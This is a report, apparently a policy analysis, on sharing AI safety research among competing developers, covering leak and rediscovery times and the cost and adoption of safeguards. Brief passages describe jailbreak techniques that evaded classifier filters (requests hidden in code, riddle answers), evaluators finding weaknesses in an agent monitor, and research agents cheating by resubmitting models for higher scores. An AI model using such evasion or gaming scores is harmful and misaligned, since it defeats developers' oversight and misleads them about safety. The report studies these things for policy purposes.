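Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it substantially reduces the risk of a powerful technology, though they do not recommend secrecy in general. In their example, major powers have refrained from using fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes, and a partial improvement in safety might persuade them to start while substantial risks remained. Researchers could also make a less powerful version safer, so that states would choose it instead.

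The leader could also share something other than the withheld research. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which a lagging state agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other technical discoveries in return. This gives the rival a reason to hold back without making the dangerous technology more tempting.

### An experiment on risk and speed

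*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports a test of how people respond to risk in a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online and paired them, with each person playing a company in a technology race. In each round, both players chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was further ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, which the players split if they were level.

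A winner could still lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60%, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback. The main analysis covered rounds from the second onwards and included 338 participants in 172 pairs.

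| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices | Setback risk for a winner who chose Unsafe that often |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 33.5% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 50.8% |

The researchers had planned to compare 60% with 90%, and they found no significant difference in how often people chose Unsafe. They added the 10% group after seeing that participants were not behaving as their original model predicted. People in that group chose Unsafe somewhat more often, and the difference was statistically significant.

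The experiment varied the risk attached to each unsafe choice, which a safety technique would also change. For total risk to be higher at a maximum of 60% than at 90%, players would have had to choose Unsafe more than 84.6% of the time, up from 56.4% at the 90% maximum. They could have done this, but their behaviour hardly changed, so the risk fell by about a third. The 10% group showed some risk compensation, but far too little to cancel the benefit, which was impossible because even a player who always chose Unsafe had only a 10% chance of a setback.

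The result is more surprising given what game theory predicts. Fernández Domingos and Han analysed a simplified version of the game with four possible strategies and found that, in equilibrium, players always choose Unsafe when the maximum risk is 60% and always choose Safe when it is 90%. Lowering the maximum from 90% to 60% should therefore have raised a winner's setback risk from zero to 60%, an extreme case of what Stafford and colleagues describe, but real players did not behave this way.

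This is some evidence against assuming that competitors will respond to a safety improvement as calculating players would. But people playing for £2 may pay less attention to probabilities than a company with lawyers, insurers and a risk department. Each person also faced only one level of risk, so nobody had to respond to a fall in their own risk. Setbacks hurt only the player who had them, whereas the models are mainly about disasters that harm everyone. That difference may not matter much, because Stafford and colleagues find that their results still hold when a disaster harms only the state that caused it.

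Participants responded more to each other than to the level of risk. They were considerably more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and they seemed to choose it more when they were behind. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and the effect of race position was not statistically significant in every version. If the pattern is real, a developer may care less about how dangerous a technology is than about whether its competitors are using it.

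### The costs of secrecy

Withholding research has the drawbacks that advocates of openness describe, including duplicated work and fewer outside checks. Having fewer outside checks is especially worrying for safety methods, because a flawed method may be worse than none. If a company wrongly believes that a technique detects deception in its models, it may release a model it would otherwise have held back. This is risk compensation without any actual improvement in safety, and outside researchers are among the people most likely to notice the mistake.

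Secrecy rarely lasts. If outsiders will learn of a finding within a few months, withholding it delays misuse only briefly, and developers who could have used it for protection meanwhile go without it. The delay may still be worthwhile when defenders need those months to prepare.

Withholding research can also keep a competitor behind, and the effects depend on how far behind it is. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state with little chance of winning tends to hold back. A state that is behind but could still win may cut corners if enmity is high, and in that case the race can become safer when it catches up. A coalition that kept a capable rival slightly behind might therefore make that rival more dangerous.

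Even publishing capability research does not necessarily make a race worse. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies developing increasingly advanced AI. In an illustrative calibration, they take 18 months to get through the most dangerous period if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule. If they all published their capability findings immediately, they would move as slowly as under the common rule, because none could get ahead and each would bear all the extra danger its own research created.

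This result challenges the assumption that secrecy slows a race, but it depends on every company publishing everything at once. Gan notes that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can use what they publish. The model also treats safety effort as fixed, so it does not show what would happen if companies shared only their safety research.

Wasil and colleagues recommend that companies decide case by case whether to publish, using a questionnaire about catastrophic risks and review boards that include safety and security staff. They also suggest storing withheld findings in private repositories that record the date. This might reduce the pressure to publish quickly, since researchers could later prove they were first. A coalition could use the same procedure, though its members would have to trust that nobody was blocking publication for commercial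 reasons.

### Research that rivals can share most safely

Some safety research raises few of these concerns. Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas where rival countries, such as the United States and China, could work together. They considered whether cooperation might advance dangerous capabilities worldwide, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software both sides use.

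After comparing four areas of research, they concluded that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be particularly suitable. Verification mechanisms are ways of checking what another party says about its AI, such as whether it is keeping an agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear verification methods during the Cold War, which helped them make progress on arms control. This kind of research looks fairly safe on the four risks, because a way to check a rival's claims does little to make anyone's models more capable, and both sides have to understand it before they will rely on it. The equipment might still let one side spy on the other.

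The *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which came out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries, identifies "areas of mutual interest" in which developers would benefit from sharing information even with competitors. These include certain verification mechanisms, risk management standards, risk evaluations, and thresholds for deciding when a risk is serious enough to require action. Song and colleagues reason that such work offers little competitive advantage, while an AI accident harms everyone. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete to sell aircraft but collaborate on safety information and standards.

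Song and colleagues cite Bucknall and colleagues for this part of their list, so the two lists are not independent. The lists also need some care when applied to evaluations, because tests for dangerous capabilities can contain the sensitive information that Bucknall and colleagues warn about. Rivals could probably agree on what a test should measure and what result should stop a release while keeping the questions private.

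Verification research might also make it safer to share other techniques. A coalition that worried about risk compensation could give a developer a new safety method on the condition that the developer not use it to justify releasing a more dangerous model. The condition would have little effect unless the coalition could check whether the developer was complying.

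## How fast safety knowledge reaches outsiders

Withholding research, whether to attract members or to prevent misuse, works only while outsiders lack it. In a 1985 study, the economist Edwin Mansfield used data from 100 American companies to measure how fast technical information leaks to rival firms. On average, rivals knew about a company's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail what the product or process was and how it worked within about a year.

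In the earlier worked example, a 12-month lead was enough to attract a developer that used all of the coalition's research, but not one that used 40% of it. Safety research may spread at a different speed from the technology in Mansfield's survey. A rival can buy a new machine and take it apart, but questioning a chatbot reveals little about how its developer trained it. On the other hand, AI developers publish many of their methods.

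A later study, *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?*, found longer delays by measuring how long scientific papers took to be cited. The most common lag between firms was 3.3 years for science, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. A citation appears only after someone has read a paper, done further research and published it, so these figures probably overstate how long firms took to learn of the work. Mansfield's figures may be too short, because a rival that knows how a process works may still need time to make it work. The lead that matters to a coalition lasts until an outsider can use the result, so its length is probably between the two estimates.

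### Papers, public tools and joint tests

AI developers and their research programmes release a good deal of safety work as soon as they have written it up. In March 2026, Zhang, Sleight and Benton published *A3*, which describes an AI agent that retrains models to fix safety failures such as sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. They also released the code, so a developer outside any coalition could have started using the agent that day.

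Companies also publish practical advice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains what the company has learned about designing tests of advanced models. The playbook may help outsiders avoid some mistakes, but reading it is no substitute for running the tests.

Public tools can bring outsiders' safety knowledge even closer to that of members. Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, tests whether a model misbehaves under pressure through simulated conversations. It runs on Inspect, free testing software from the UK's AI Security Institute. Anthropic has also released code for circuit tracing, which follows the steps inside a model that lead to an answer. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope provides ready-made interpretability tools for its Gemma models, whose weights are public. A holdout could use these methods without inventing them, though it would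 have to adapt some of the software to its own models.

Publication dates show when a company's lead ended but seldom when it began, so outsiders usually can't tell from them how much of a lead a coalition could have offered its members. A coalition that shared a tool from the start could offer a year's lead if the company would otherwise use it internally for a year before releasing it, but no lead if the company would release it as soon as it worked.

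Joint work between competitors can also become public quickly. On 27 August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests each had run on the other's public models. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* reports that Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models at least as well aligned overall as its own. Anthropic was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, particularly about misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when some conflicted, but less good at resisting some jailbreaks.

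The two companies had these findings before anyone else, but only briefly. The advantage they kept was the experience of testing a competitor's models with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. By the time they published, both had released newer models that they said were better, so some of the detailed results were already going out of date for everyone.

### Staff and outside evaluators

Researchers take what they know with them when they change jobs. In May 2024, Jan Leike moved to Anthropic from OpenAI, where he had co-led the team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. A contract can stop researchers from taking documents, but they will probably still remember which experiments failed. A new employer can therefore get some tacit knowledge within weeks, although one recruit won't know everything their old team knows.

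Knowledge also spreads between people who don't change jobs. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff has said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. This probably helps companies in the same city more than those on another continent, so the lead time over a Chinese developer may be longer than over one in San Francisco.

Companies can make informal sharing risky. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers it suspected of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said they had broken clear rules on sensitive information. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three dispute this account, and that one of them, Mikita Balesni, had been working with other companies on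 keeping AI systems possible to monitor. In their letter, they said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate to discuss safety problems with outsiders, which would lengthen lead times even for findings that OpenAI did not want to keep secret.

Outside evaluators can carry knowledge between companies because several companies employ the same ones. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, published two reviews of parts of Anthropic's latest risk report, one in October 2026 and one in November. Between the two reviews, it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents, in which a METR employee and a Redwood Research researcher had found new weaknesses. An evaluator who has learned how to get past one company's monitor will have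 a better idea of what to try on the next company's, and can use that knowledge without revealing anything confidential.

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI worried that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals. Precautions under discussion in October 2026 included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That bar would delay leaks through evaluators by at least the length of an assignment, but it would do little to stop them from sharing what they remembered afterwards.

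OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire show how much an evaluator may see and how much of that may reach the public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the evaluators can get access to source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on what each assessment needs. Critics thought this access was too narrow. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes a safety researcher who objected that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed able to speak to its staff.

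Apollo's terms are the most detailed. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo to protect its intellectual property. Competitors will therefore see Apollo's conclusions, but may not see enough of the evidence to copy the methods behind them.

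Other evaluators work under similar limits. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's public account. Anthropic has offered METR access like an employee's, but told its own staff not to share some kinds of information, including the designs of its models. A safety method can still spread under these rules if it reveals little about the model it came from.

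Evaluators can also keep knowledge from the companies they test. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which AVERI, an organisation that promotes independent AI audits, used a system that prevented Google from seeing an evaluator's test questions. If this works at other companies, a coalition could let many developers take its held-out tests without trusting them not to record the questions. A developer outside the coalition might then get a score but learn almost nothing that would help it pass next time.

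### Disclosure required by law

Some safety information reaches rivals because governments require companies to publish it. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, though they can leave out trade secrets. Starting in January 2028, an Illinois law will go further by requiring developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits and publish summaries, according to MINT Research.

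Many companies had already published such frameworks voluntarily. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria and found that new laws increasingly build on these frameworks. A competitor can learn from a framework which dangers a company tests for and what result would make that company act, but still has to work out how to run the tests and what to do when a model fails.

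Legal disclosure therefore reduces the lead on plans and policies more than the lead on methods. Holdouts covered by the law also have to publish their own frameworks, whether or not they join the coalition. A coalition can't attract them with information that every large competitor has to make public.

### What companies keep back

Some evidence suggests that companies are publishing less freely than they used to. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had imposed a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before publishing. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than competitors' models.

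The embargo apparently covered commercially important papers, which may include only some safety research. Six months is a quarter of the 24-month useful life in the earlier example. A six-month lead alone would not have persuaded even a developer that used everything, because the lead would be worth 25 and joining cost 30. But the embargo starts once a paper exists, so the full lead would also include the time spent writing the paper and the time outsiders then need to apply it.

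Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who had left OpenAI, wrote in July 2025 that the company did not publish most of its safety work and should do more to get it out. He said the work mainly concerned practical risks, such as hate speech, self-harm, biological weapons and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). A researcher still at OpenAI replied that the company published most of its research on the risk of human extinction and that the unpublished work was usually more practical. Another person with experience there recalled resistance to publishing some projects on extinction risk.

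These are individual recollections, and outsiders can't check what fraction of the work they cover. If they are roughly right, the unpublished work may be a good incentive to join a coalition. A company that sells a chatbot can directly use a better way to stop prompt injection, and it might value that more than a study of how future systems could deceive their developers.

Anthropic seems to decide case by case whether to publish its safety research. Its researchers have described a policy of publishing safety work even when it hurts the company commercially, but they also said some work stays internal. Teams weigh a paper's usefulness against the risk of misuse and the effort of writing it.

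The effort of writing a paper can keep safety research private even when no one intends to hide it. A team that has fixed a problem may have little reason to spend another month preparing a paper for strangers, but it could explain the fix to another company's engineers in an afternoon. A coalition might therefore get a real lead just by having its members talk regularly, without threatening to withhold anything.

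Self-driving car companies have shared less, although their records of crashes and near-crashes could help everyone build safer cars. The people Sandhaus and colleagues interviewed for *My Precious Crash Data* (2025) regarded safety knowledge as private and as a source of competitive advantage for their companies. The data was also expensive to prepare and contained much of what a company had learned about making its cars safe, so sharing it even between the company's own teams caused political difficulties.

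Like crash data, the records an AI company keeps of its own systems' failures could show a competitor which failures are common and how the company found them. The comparison works less well for research on rare catastrophes. Customers rarely notice such research, so companies have less commercial reason to guard it, and more of it probably leaks.

A count of each company's safety papers might help show whether publication is slowing, but it would not measure how much safety knowledge reaches outsiders. A company could publish twice as many papers while keeping a larger share of its best work private. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave Anthropic the highest overall grade, partly for its technical research, but that grade doesn't measure how much a developer outside the coalition is missing.

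### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by roughly four months on general measures of ability. Developers may not be able to keep safety research from each other for the same length of time. If they could, and the research stayed useful for 24 months, coalition members would have exclusive use of it for only a sixth of that period.

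The lag measures how long one developer takes to match another's results, whatever the means. Suppose a company discovers a training method in January, and in May a competitor independently finds a different method that works equally well. The lag is four months, even though nothing leaked. If instead the competitor reads about the method in January but cannot buy enough chips to use it until the following January, the lag is a year, even though the knowledge leaked immediately.

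Distillation can also shorten the lag without passing on much safety knowledge. Tests of general ability leave out most of what a safety coalition would share. A developer's model can match its competitors at mathematics even if the developer has no idea how to tell whether the model is lying. The four-month figure is mainly evidence that a coalition should not expect a large capability advantage to last, and it is little evidence about how long a safety advantage would last.

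### Rediscovery by automated researchers

An outsider may not need a leak if it can easily work out the same thing itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested whether AI agents could do this kind of research. They had teams of agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to train a small model out of each of ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks.

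Each team began with a survey of published research. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a method, wrote a short paper describing it, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip and sent the result to a separate evaluator. It could see its scores and the other agents' methods before trying again. The score was the share of the gap the method closed between the original model and a perfect result. It combined results from three to five public tests so that an agent could not succeed by improving on just one.

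Chen and colleagues did not let the agents copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the test questions. They also rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. To check that the improvements were real, they looked for them on another test the agents never saw, in conversations run by Petri, and in larger models.

The agents improved on all ten failures. The best-scoring method for each also beat the original model on the unseen test, and the selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also helped in almost every case in the Petri conversations. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the failure.

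The researchers also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours to develop each one. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead. For deception, the agents closed an average of 85% of the gap across several runs, while six researchers' proposals averaged 20%.

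The comparison favored the agents because only they could learn from their results and try again. Their figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. The low cost of the search matters more for lead time. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, so a team of five working for the full 48 hours would use about $960 of AI services. Training 150 versions of the model at half an hour each would take about 75 hours on one chip.

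If a holdout can rediscover a finding on its own, secrecy loses much of its effect. The lead time lasts only until the finding leaks or an outsider rediscovers it, whichever comes first. The table applies this to two hypothetical findings, each worth 100 over 24 months to a developer that would use all of it.

| Finding | Months until it leaks | Months to rediscover it | Lead time in months | Value of the lead |
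|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fix for a failure that public tests measure | 12 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| A fix for a failure that only members have seen | 12 | 18 | 12 | 50 |

If members guarded their research so well that leaks took 18 months, the lead on the second finding would grow to 18 months and be worth 75, while the lead on the first would still be one month. A coalition should therefore focus on protecting findings that outsiders would have trouble reaching alone, and it could publish many of the others without losing much.

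Several results suggest that outsiders would find much the same methods as members. The agents mostly refined techniques from published research, and on sycophancy 98% of their methods trained the model on its own better answers. Another company's agents would start from the same papers. In 30 further runs, Chen and colleagues started the agents with a human researcher's idea, and those runs did about as well as runs without one. An early hint about what a competitor was trying might therefore save a holdout little time. A method that members had already tested thoroughly could still be worth more.

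Rediscovery may depend on access to published research. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey of published research from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%. They tried this only once, so the difference could be partly chance. If companies stopped publishing, outsiders' agents would have less to build on, and lead times might grow again.

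The study covers the easiest kind of safety research to automate, because public tests already existed for every failure. Chen and colleagues note that agents cannot improve a score for a problem nobody has learned to measure. Some failures may also appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, which makes each attempt slow and expensive. A coalition whose members noticed such a problem first could have a long lead, and it would share, among other things, the knowledge that the problem existed.

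Automated research could also help members keep their lead by making old findings obsolete sooner. If members replaced their methods every two months instead of every two years, a one-month lead would cover half of a method's useful life. But each method would probably be worth less in total, because a better one would soon replace it.

### Whether the strongest models keep the advantage

Easy rediscovery of safety findings might just move the advantage to the company whose AI does the best research. A company with a very capable model could run thousands of experiments while its competitors were still trying to make their agents reliable. It would hardly need their safety research, but they would need its research, or at least access to its model.

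One experiment in the study counts somewhat against this. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours, and the best of them closed 65% of the gap on the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8 scored 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training. So a developer may make good progress without the strongest research agent available, at least on failures it can measure.

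Chen and colleagues gave the weaker and stronger agents different tasks, so this doesn't show that weaker agents are as good as stronger ones. Sonnet 5 was also nearly as capable as the model it was working on. A developer whose agents were several generations behind might do much worse, particularly if it could not tell when they were cheating. Even Opus 4.8 tried to cheat in 2.4% of the 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score by chance.

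Anthropic has released the software that organises the agents, so an outsider mainly needs a capable model. As long as companies sell such models to everyone, rediscovery will probably shorten the coalition's lead over most developers, including those far from the frontier. If companies started keeping their best research agents to themselves or their partners, a coalition could offer access to those agents as a benefit of membership. Like other exclusive access, this would appeal less to the largest holdouts.

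Automation probably shortens a coalition's lead over outsiders on well-understood failures, but it may lengthen the lead on failures that only a few companies have the models and computing power to study. The coalition would then gain less from pooling many routine fixes and more from working on problems that have no good tests yet.

### Measuring lead time directly

Asking AI developers what Mansfield asked about, how soon their rivals learn of new work, would be a cheap start. A better study would follow a sample of individual safety findings at several companies and record four dates for each one:

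- when the company first got the method to work
- when an outsider first learned of it
- when an outsider first got a comparable result on its own model
- when the company stopped finding the method useful.

The time from the first date to the third is the lead time, and the time from the first to the last is the useful life. The second date would help researchers tell whether an outsider had copied the method or found it independently. Researchers would have to include findings that did not leak during the study, since leaving them out would make leads look shorter than they are. They should also weight each finding by its value, because a hundred minor fixes that leak in a week may matter less than one important method that stays private for a year.

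Companies would be reluctant to show such records to each other, but an evaluator that already works inside several of them could collect the dates and publish only the averages. The dated private archives that Wasil and colleagues recommend for withheld research would make the first date easier to establish.

The Frontier Model Forum could run an experiment as part of its planned sharing with non-members. It could randomly choose whether to send each non-urgent finding to a non-member now or in six months. Just before sending the delayed findings, it could test how well the non-member handled the problems addressed by each set. If the non-member did equally well on both, either it had caught up on the delayed findings in less than six months or the findings it received early had made no difference. Also testing the non-member on both sets at the start would show which explanation was right.

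## Whether developers use safety research they can get for free

A holdout that leaves most published safety methods unused would probably realise only a small share, *a*, of the pooled research's value. The coalition's offer would then fail because the holdout had little use for the research, even if none of it leaked.

Developers' use of published safety research is an imperfect guide to their demand for a coalition's research, because a developer outside the coalition might ignore published work and still want the more practical work that some companies keep private. The most useful evidence is therefore about whether developers use published methods similar to those a coalition would share.

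### The safety tax and absorptive capacity

A developer may leave a free method unused because of its safety tax, the extra cost or lost performance that the developer bears for as long as the method runs. The developer also has trouble passing this tax on to customers. Askell and colleagues point out that people who buy AI systems usually can't judge how safe the systems are, and so can't decide to pay more for a safer one.

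A developer may also lack the skill to use outside research. In 1990 the management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal called this skill absorptive capacity, meaning a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it commercially. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. If they are right, a company with no safety researchers would get little from other companies' safety papers, whether those were public or shared only within a coalition.

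The two obstacles fit in one condition. Let *g* be what a method is worth to the developer, *t* its safety tax over the time the developer would use it, and *m* the one-off cost of learning to install it. The developer uses the method if

*g* > *t* + *m*.

Suppose *g* is 5, *t* is 2 and *m* is 6. The developer won't use the method, but would if help from experienced engineers reduced *m* to 1. If *g* were only 1, the method would not be worth running even if somebody else installed it for free.

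Restricting the method to members changes neither *t* nor *m*. It might raise *g* a little, if members could advertise a protection their competitors lacked. But advertising helps only with protections customers care about, and developers already have a reason to use those.

### Methods that help customers and methods that protect strangers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is probably the most widely used technique to come out of safety research. Nearly every company that sells a chatbot now trains it with some version of the method, including companies that have published little or no safety research of their own. The method also made their products better, so for most developers *g* was far larger than *t* + *m*, and they would have adopted it even if nobody had mentioned safety.

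Safeguards against catastrophic misuse, such as a filter that stops someone from getting help with a nerve agent, mostly protect people who are not the developer's customers. Askell and colleagues compare such harms to a fault in a car's brakes, which endangers pedestrians as well as the people who bought the car.

One example from AI is facial recognition, which governments could use to suppress political speech. A company might sincerely prefer to build a system that nobody could misuse this way, but if no law makes it liable, the safeguards might cost it more than they save. Microsoft called for regulation of the technology for this reason.

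A company also has some reason to keep its model from helping with a massacre, because it would face lawsuits and new regulation, and many of its staff would be horrified. But *g* is likely to be much smaller than for feedback training, so a modest tax or a shortage of skilled engineers could prevent adoption.

### What Anthropic's filters cost

Constitutional classifiers, filters that Anthropic developed to stop jailbreaks, are a good test case because the company has published both the method and its drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how to build them. The developer writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which might permit explaining school chemistry but forbid explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model then writes many example questions and answers of both kinds, and smaller models learn from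 these to tell permitted content from forbidden. One filter reads the user's request, and another scores the answer as the model produces it and can cut it off partway through.

With the filters, the model refused more than 95% of new jailbreak attempts in automated tests, compared with 14% when it had only its ordinary training. A developer that relies on such training alone is therefore missing a lot of protection.

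Sharma and colleagues report that the filters added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model and raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points. A company that spends $100 million a year on answering users would spend another $23.7 million. It would also refuse 3,800 more of every million requests, including some harmless ones. A developer under pressure to cut prices could easily decide against using the filters.

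A year later, filtering took much less computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first built a stronger filter that reads each answer together with the question, which took about 50% more computation than the previous type. In their final system, a very light filter checks every exchange, using calculations the model has already done in producing its answer, and passes only suspicious exchanges to a heavier filter. This system needs less than a fortieth of the computation the stronger filter did. When they ran it silently on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of requests.

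Cunningham and colleagues compare the new system's cost with that of their own stronger filter, not with that of the 2025 system. If a filter of the 2025 type still added 23.7%, the stronger filter would add about 36% and the new system a little under 1%. This estimate is rough because the filters guarded different models, but it suggests that the company in the example would now pay about $1 million a year instead of $23.7 million.

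To install the filters, a developer working from the paper would have to fill in some details that Sharma and colleagues left out to keep the system secure. Even Anthropic made a mistake in its test system, which sent users up to 128 more tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word) after the filter had flagged an answer.

The developer would also have to keep improving its filters. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get past the earlier type by scattering a request through computer code or having the model answer in riddles. A company that had copied the 2025 design and then moved its engineers to other work would have been left with a filter that had known weaknesses. The 2026 paper had 29 authors, all at Anthropic. The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, that its safety centre has "10+" technical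 staff, who handle filters and all its other safety work.

Several developers say they use similar filters, although none of these statements shows how well the filters work. In its risk framework, xAI (now SpaceXAI) lists filters on inputs and outputs among its protections against malicious use. Meta's framework says its measures against chemical and biological misuse may include systems that block high-risk answers after release. Z.ai reported that its safety centre works on classifiers.

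Filters do little for developers that publish the weights of their best models, as DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral do, because anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter. These companies could still filter the versions they host, but a determined attacker would use a downloaded copy. For them, *g* in the condition above is therefore close to zero, however cheap the filter becomes. They would gain more from research on safeguards that are hard to remove from a downloaded model. The Future of Life Institute found no tamper-resistant safeguards in the weights that any of the three had released.

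### What outside tests show about adoption

The Future of Life Institute's latest index, from July 2026, is the broadest comparison of what developers do. Seven outside experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators and evidence gathered up to 3 June. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4, followed by OpenAI (2.28), Google DeepMind (2.01) and Meta (1.32). Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud scored just below 0.9, and xAI (0.65), DeepSeek (0.47) and Mistral (0.33) failed. The experts did not grade Moonshot.

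Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) had already found a clear divide between the same top three developers and the rest, and the divide remained after another half-year of free papers and tools.

However, the overall grades are a poor measure of whether companies use published research. They also cover topics such as whistleblower protection and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence. The Institute relies mainly on public information and says it is hard to tell whether a company does little or just discloses little. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not answer its survey.

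The test results it collected are more useful here. The table combines results from three tests of models available in May 2026 with the Institute's count of each company's technical papers on extreme risks since 2023. SimpleSafetyTests consists of plainly harmful requests, and HarmBench measures resistance to jailbreaks. Both are part of a Stanford suite that scores models from 0 to 1, where higher is safer. The virology questions are ones that experts picked from the restricted Virology Capabilities Test because a model should refuse them.

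| Developer | Plainly harmful requests | Jailbreaks | Dangerous virology questions answered | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.00 | 0.94 | 42.3% | 46 |
| xAI | 0.98 | 0.91 | 43.9% | 0 |
| OpenAI | 1.00 | 0.99 | 84.0% | 28 |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.80 | 98.4% | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.93 | 0.87 | 99.5% | 40 |
| Alibaba | 1.00 | 0.99 | 99.5% | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 0.98 | 0.68 | 100% | 0 |
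| Mistral | 0.91 | 0.47 | 100% | 0 |

The Institute's report describes the figures in the virology column as refusal rates, but it averages them with scores for which lower is better. They therefore appear to be the share of questions that each model answered, and the table presents them that way. If they were refusal rates, the conclusions drawn from that column would be reversed.

On this reading, the results mostly fit the contrast between methods that help customers and methods that protect strangers. Every developer in the table has trained its model to refuse most plainly harmful requests, which loses almost no sales and avoids embarrassing headlines. But six of the eight models answered at least 84% of the virology questions. Alibaba's model shows the contrast most clearly, since it did about as well as any other model on the two general tests and answered nearly every virology question.

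The safety tax may explain part of the difference. Many people who ask hard questions about viruses are scientists, and a company that refuses them loses useful customers. Virology questions are also harder to recognise as dangerous than requests for help with a murder. And the results could depend on whether the testers accessed each model through the company's filters.

Two results do not fit a simple division between careful leaders and careless holdouts. Google DeepMind has published 40 safety papers and has the skill to build a filter, but its model answered almost everything. xAI has published none, and the Institute found no evidence that it has a meaningful safety team, yet its model answered about as few virology questions as Anthropic's. A company can apparently block one well-defined kind of request without much safety research if it decides to.

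xAI has been much less careful elsewhere. The Institute's reviewers failed it on current harms, citing reports that people used its Grok model to produce sexual images of children and to undress people in photographs. A coalition can't assume that a developer which uses one safety method will want the rest of the pool.

Meta is harder to judge because none of these tests had results for its latest model, Muse Spark. It has published nine papers on extreme risks, more than any other company outside the top three, and its new framework was one reason it rose from sixth place to fourth. But the Institute's reviewers thought the framework was inadequate on chemical and biological risks, where a filter would matter most.

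### Too little know-how or too little motive

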